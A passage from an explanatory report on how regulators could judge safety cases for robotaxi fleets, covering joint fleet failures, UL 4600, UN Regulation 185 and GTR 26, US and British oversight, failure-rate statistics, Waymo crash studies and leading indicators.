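The result is half the permitted rate. The operator has to multiply because it has too few recordings to prove the claim directly. Even if none of the 3,000 encounters involved a long delay, they would only support a rate below one in 1,000, by a rule explained later. Direct proof would take about 15,000 encounters without a long delay.

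Multiplying the two rates is valid only if a car is no more likely to wait for help when it has failed to move by itself. On an ordinary day that may be roughly true. In the San Francisco blackout, the same event confused the cars and filled the queue for help, and dispatchers once waited 53 minutes on the hotline. Suppose that in a citywide emergency one car in ten fails to clear the way, and help comes too late for half of those. One encounter in 20 then causes a long delay. If only 1% of encounters happen in such emergencies, the overall rate is

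0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0006

or about one in 1,670, three times the permitted rate. More than 80% of the long delays would happen in the emergencies, when they matter most. The operator's recordings come from ordinary traffic, so they contain nothing that could contradict these figures. The 10,000 assistance requests have the same weakness, since most of them probably concerned parked lorries and closed lanes.

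The operator could repair the case by making a separate claim about emergencies and supporting it with an outage drill like the one described earlier. It could also change the fleet so that the argument no longer depends on remote help, for example by having cars leave the traffic lane on their own when help is slow to arrive. More recordings of ordinary days would not strengthen the case.

According to Fischer, a bill in Congress, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would give reviewers some fixed nationwide thresholds like California's: 30 seconds to answer an emergency hotline and two minutes to comply with an order to avoid an area. Such an order could last up to 72 hours. The bill would also require NHTSA to set minimum performance standards within two years. A city could test the two-minute limit by issuing an order and timing the response, which is much easier than judging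 an argument.

### UL 4600 and its independent assessor

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. The standards organisation UL first published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman, the engineer who commented on the San Francisco blackout, led the drafting. It requires the developer to state its safety claims, argue for them and supply evidence, but it does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests. It lists many topics that the case must address, from sensors and machine learning to maintenance and the behaviour of people near the vehicle. Some topics are compulsory, while for others the developer may explain why they do not apply.

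The lists are useful because people who write safety cases tend to forget the same things, but covering every item does not guarantee that the answers are good. A developer could address "loss of communication" with a page about one car that loses its signal in a tunnel, and never consider 800 cars losing it at the same time.

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the vehicles are in use. In the example above, one indicator would be the share of encounters in which a car needs help. If it rises from 1% to 3%, the first step of the argument is false, and the operator has to revise the case even if no ambulance has yet been delayed.

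The standard requires an assessor with relevant expertise to examine whether the case conforms to it. The assessor must be independent of the team that wrote the case but can work for the same company. An outside reader therefore needs to know who employed the assessor, which software version the assessment covered, and which objections remained open. Acceptance means that the case meets the standard, not that the assessor has measured the fleet's safety. An assessor who received only evidence about single vehicles cannot have judged the fleet.

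### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26), which share most of their content but belong to different treaties, also rely on safety cases. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show that their automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A government approval authority reviews the safety case under the Regulation, while a designated assessor may do so under the GTR, depending on the country. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests, so an authority that doubts a claim about a fleet could investigate it.

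The table sets out the main duties, with a question about joint behaviour that an examiner could add to each.

| Part of the rules | Manufacturer's duty | Question about the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run audited procedures for managing safety over the ADS's whole life | Who can suspend the service when many cars stop, and at what point must they do it? |
| Safety case | Submit claims, arguments and evidence | Does any claim concern several vehicles at once? |
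| Virtual, track and real-world tests | Validate the ADS in all three, with credible test tools | How many vehicles with this ADS took part in the same test? |
| In-service monitoring | Report on performance and certain occurrences after vehicles enter use | Would 100 simultaneous stops without a crash trigger a report? |

The three kinds of testing compensate for one another's weaknesses. A simulation can include hundreds of vehicles and repeat a rare event, but it may misrepresent people and radio links. A track has real vehicles but room for only a few. Public roads have real traffic, but a tester cannot arrange a blackout there. Most of the evidence for a claim about a fleet comes from simulation, so the simulation's credibility matters more than it would for a claim about a single car.

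The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected in February that the draft GTR's credibility rules extended to the qualifications of individual staff who work on simulation tools. It also objected that the draft set no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation, which could leave manufacturers testing indefinitely. The second objection is also the more serious one for an outside observer, because without a benchmark two authorities could read the same case and reach opposite conclusions.

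The Alliance said much the same about the comparison with a competent and careful driver, which has no agreed measure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed guidance leaves the choice of approach to manufacturers, who may combine several and should explain how they apply the standard. The guidance does not presume that any approach is better than the others. That flexibility suits very different vehicles, but it also lets a manufacturer pick the approach that makes its system look best. A reviewer should ask what result another approach would have given.

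Regulation 185 also contains requirements with no matching provision for assessment, and assessment provisions that match no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a British paper from October 2026. An authority could therefore know what a manufacturer must achieve without knowing how to check it. The European Commission says more work is needed on several subjects, including how to test whether a safety case is suitable. Governments have created a workshop on applying the rules, which first met on 15 October, and the working party sent a guidance document to the UN vehicle forum's session of 16–20 November. GlobalAutoRegs says the guidance offers explanation and examples but adds no new obligations.

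### The legal status of the two texts

The UN forum voted for both texts on 24 June 2026, but neither became binding on manufacturers that day. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the United States, China, Japan and Europe voted in favour.

The United Nations notice of 30 July 2026 began the six-month period for objections to Regulation 185. Unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object, the Regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. It will not apply from that date in countries that have objected or said they do not intend to apply it then. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the Regulation would enter into force in roughly a month, which the official notice contradicts.

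GTR 26 needs no such waiting period, because the vote established it, but it takes effect only through national law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China has told the working party that its regulation builds on the GTR draft and adds more detailed provisions. An examiner therefore has to read the national text, without which an operator's statement that it "complies with GTR 26" means little.

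### Whether the UN rules cover joint behaviour

The two texts probably contain no specific requirement on joint behaviour, though the evidence is indirect. Published summaries describe duties for the ADS, its user and its manufacturer, but none for a group of vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs also lists remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects that the original texts did not address. The Commission's October proposal to add a recovery plan for fleet-level failures would make little sense if the rules already required one. Searching the final documents, ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137 for the Regulation and ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139 for the GTR, would settle the question.

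Some general clauses might still apply to a group of vehicles. Under the draft that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes, the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause collisions" and must obey traffic rules. Two cars that wait indefinitely for each other to go satisfy the first clause. An authority could argue that they break the second, because traffic rules commonly forbid needless obstruction, but each manufacturer could answer that its car was waiting for the other.

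Type approval applies to a design, so the same approval covers ten cars or 10,000, even though a remote assistance team that can handle ten may fail with 10,000. In the European Union's existing rules for driverless vehicles, the European Commission also left out the data format that vehicles of different makes would need to exchange messages in a platoon.

### The United States and Britain

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority has to accept a safety case before a driverless car enters service. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and seek a recall. From June 2025 to the end of that year, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an automated driving system and 787 involving driver assistance systems. Its follow-up with companies under the crash-reporting order had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026.

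NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on the safety case. According to the agency's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, this will be its first such guidance since 2017. A company could ignore the guidance without breaking any rule, but a court or a city might ask why it did.

In March 2026, NHTSA started work on performance requirements for ADSs, which may lead to binding rules. By law, these requirements must be practicable and objective. It is hard to write such a requirement for being "as safe as a competent and careful driver", but easy to write one for leaving a closed area within two minutes of an order. However, meeting that time limit depends on the operator's control centre as well as the vehicle, and may need a different kind of regulation.

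NHTSA has more direct control over vehicles that need an exemption from existing standards, for example because they have no steering wheel. It can now attach operating conditions to an exemption and change them as the fleet develops. Fischer reports that Zoox received permission to deploy up to 2,500 exempt robotaxis a year for two years. A suitable condition would limit the number of cars until the operator passes an outage drill, but it would not apply to a fleet whose cars meet existing standards.

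Britain has planned for a regulator that keeps checking the safety case while the vehicles are in use. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, Perren, Balcombe and colleagues (2022) proposed a scheme to the Department for Transport for driverless pods and shuttles with a top speed of 20 miles per hour. The manufacturer writes a safety case for the vehicle, and the operator writes another for the deployment. If an event shows that either case is no longer valid, the company must tell the regulator immediately. The regulator can impose sanctions, and a company that misleads it by withholding data may face prosecution.

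A claim about a whole fleet belongs naturally in the second document, because the number of vehicles, the staff who support them and the streets they use are properties of the deployment. The duty to report an invalidated case would also cover a stoppage that hurt nobody, if the operator had claimed such stoppages would not happen. The operator could avoid this duty by claiming less, so the regulator needs to decide which claims are compulsory.

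This was a proposal for slow vehicles, not current law. Parliament has since passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires a safety standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers and creates powers to regulate vehicles in use. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

The choice of standard is still disputed. Perren and colleagues report that a public consultation considered three standards, none of which won majority support: a competent and careful driver, a driver who is never at fault in an accident, and a driver who is better than average. Perren and colleagues suggest comparing automated fleets with licensed commercial fleets, whose professional drivers already have to report collisions and near misses. This would be stricter and more relevant than a comparison with all drivers, some of whom are drunk or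 driving worn-out cars.

### What a clean record can prove

Operators often support a claim by pointing out that something has never happened. Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is the 95% upper bound, and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but it may not be zero.

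For road deaths, each mile driven counts as a trial. NHTSA estimated about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in the United States in 2024, and 1.06 in the first half of 2025. To show that its rate is below 1.2, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death. To show that it is below 1.06, the fleet would need 283 million, because a lower rate takes more miles to demonstrate. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same method with an earlier rate of 1.09 and obtained 275 million miles.

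A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need 20 months to cover 250 million miles. By then the operator would have changed its software many times, so the figure would describe a mixture of versions. The reviewer also has to decide whether to count every death in a crash that involves one of the cars or only the deaths the cars caused. For Waymo, only the first count would include a person killed in San Francisco in January 2025 by a speeding car, in a crash that also involved an empty, stationary Waymo.

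The strength of evidence about fleet-wide halts depends on how long the fleet has operated. An operator with 1,000 cars may describe a year without a halt as 1,000 car-years, but a halt is one event for the whole fleet, so the operator has observed one fleet-year. The upper bound is therefore three halts a year. A fleet that averages one halt a year has a 37% chance of going a given year without one. Supporting a claim of less than one halt per decade would take 30 years without a halt.

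A record with a few events is not much more precise. If a regulator counted two halts in one year, the 95% interval for the long-run rate would run from about one every four years to seven a year. Waiting for better statistics is therefore unrealistic, so a reviewer has to rely mainly on evidence about causes, such as outage drills, staffing figures and the list of servers every car depends on.

### When 1,000 vehicles count as 20

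The halt is an extreme case, in which all the cars fail together. For events in which they only tend to fail together, statisticians use the design effect. If m vehicles form a group and the correlation between any two of them is ρ (rho), the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of vehicles by the design effect gives the number of independent vehicles that would provide the same information. The design effect is 1 when the vehicles fail independently (ρ = 0), but when they always fail together (ρ = 1), 1,000 vehicles provide only as much information as one.

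Suppose 1,000 robotaxis have a correlation ρ of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51, so they count as about 20 independent vehicles. A fleet of 10,000 would still count as about 20, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here.

| Correlation between vehicles | Design effect for 1,000 vehicles | Equivalent independent vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 500 |
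| 0.01 | 11 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 20 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

A day without failures is weaker evidence when failures are correlated across vehicles. If none of the 1,000 vehicles fails on one day and they are independent, the upper bound for the daily failure rate is 0.3%. If they provide only as much information as 20 independent vehicles, the bound is about 14%. The second figure is approximate because the formula describes the precision of an average, and a day with no failures is a special case, but correlation does raise the bound. If days are independent, a year provides about 7,200 vehicle-days of information, instead of the 365,000 that the operator might quote.

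The correlation is the hardest number to obtain. If no vehicle has failed, an examiner can't tell from the data whether vehicles fail together. The examiner can estimate the correlation from milder events that do occur, such as hard stops or requests for help, by measuring how strongly they cluster by day and district. This estimate is a starting point, but a blackout can create a correlation that never appears on ordinary days. The correlation also depends on the type of event. Crashes with cyclists on different streets may be almost independent, while failures after a software update are not, so a year of driving can be good evidence about those crashes but poor evidence about update failures.

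### Robotaxi crash rates against human drivers

The strongest published evidence in favour of robotaxis concerns crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) covers Waymo's driving without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The benchmark in this peer-reviewed study is the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers on non-freeway streets in the same areas. The study adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for unreported ones.

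Compared with that benchmark, Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. It also had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, but these are uncommon, so that figure is much less certain, with an interval from roughly 40% to 99%. Waymo has since published results on its website for more than twice the distance.

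Critics reasonably object that the researchers worked for Waymo, which decides what data to release beyond what it must report, and that the adjustment for unreported human crashes is an estimate. The benchmark also includes impaired drivers and old cars, so it does not show whether a robotaxi is safer than a sober professional driving a new car. Koopman has argued that the mileage is too small to draw conclusions about deaths, and the 250-million-mile figure supports his argument.

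An insurance study partly answers one of these objections. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those for recent human-driven cars. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that Waymo's cars crash more often than human drivers on these streets. Other companies cannot rely on this result, because their systems and cities are different.

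A crash rate per mile, however low, doesn't settle how risky the fleet is as a whole. A car that blocks a fire engine for an hour adds no crashes and no miles, so the most serious failures during the San Francisco blackout hardly affect the rate. An average also doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. If 1,000 cars each block a lane for one hour a year, the yearly total is 1,000 car-hours regardless of timing. When the blockages happen at random moments, the city usually has no blocked lanes and occasionally one. When they all happen in the same hour, 1,000 lanes are blocked at once.

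Past mileage also does not rule out a rare event that would injure many people at once. Suppose a faulty update would injure 50 people, and such an update is released once every ten years on average. These updates add five injuries a year to the long-run average, but a three-year record has a 74% chance of including none of them. A regulator can accept the crash comparison as good evidence that these cars rarely injure people in ordinary traffic and still require separate evidence about updates, outages and evacuation orders.

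### Leading indicators

Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators because they can only be counted after the harm has occurred. Leading indicators, such as near misses, provide data sooner. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, another report on Britain's plans, concludes that a single measure based on traffic statistics is not enough and that a regulator needs both leading and lagging indicators.

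In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of two leading indicators, distance headway and time-to-collision, to the UN working group. Distance headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead. Time-to-collision is that gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second would hit it in two seconds at that speed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the test used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded volunteers driving their own cars.

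The Commission used the area under the curve to measure how well each indicator separates crashes from normal driving. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen crash scores as more dangerous on the indicator than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Headway reached 0.883 and time-to-collision 0.832, which are good results for such simple measures.

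The areas are less informative about automated fleets. The drivers were human, and an ADS may keep a different distance from other cars or crash for different reasons. An indicator that detects a crash already under way may also give little warning of one next month. It would be useful to a regulator only if it rose across a fleet before the fleet's crashes did, which needs a separate test. The areas also don't show how many false alarms a particular threshold would produce when nearly all driving is normal.

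Neither time-to-collision nor headway would detect the joint failures considered here. Two cars that wait for each other have a closing speed of zero, so their time-to-collision is infinite, which is the safest possible reading. Their headway is the same as in any queue at a red light. During a fleet-wide halt, both measures could look better than on a normal day because hardly anything is moving.

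The warning signals suggested earlier for fleet stoppages, such as the rate of requests for help, are better candidates. Nobody can yet calculate a meaningful area under the curve for them, because the public record contains only three large stoppages, in two cities. A regulator could start with smaller events. If it required the group reports proposed earlier, a few large fleets might supply dozens of cases a year, enough to find out which measurements rise before an event and how many minutes before.
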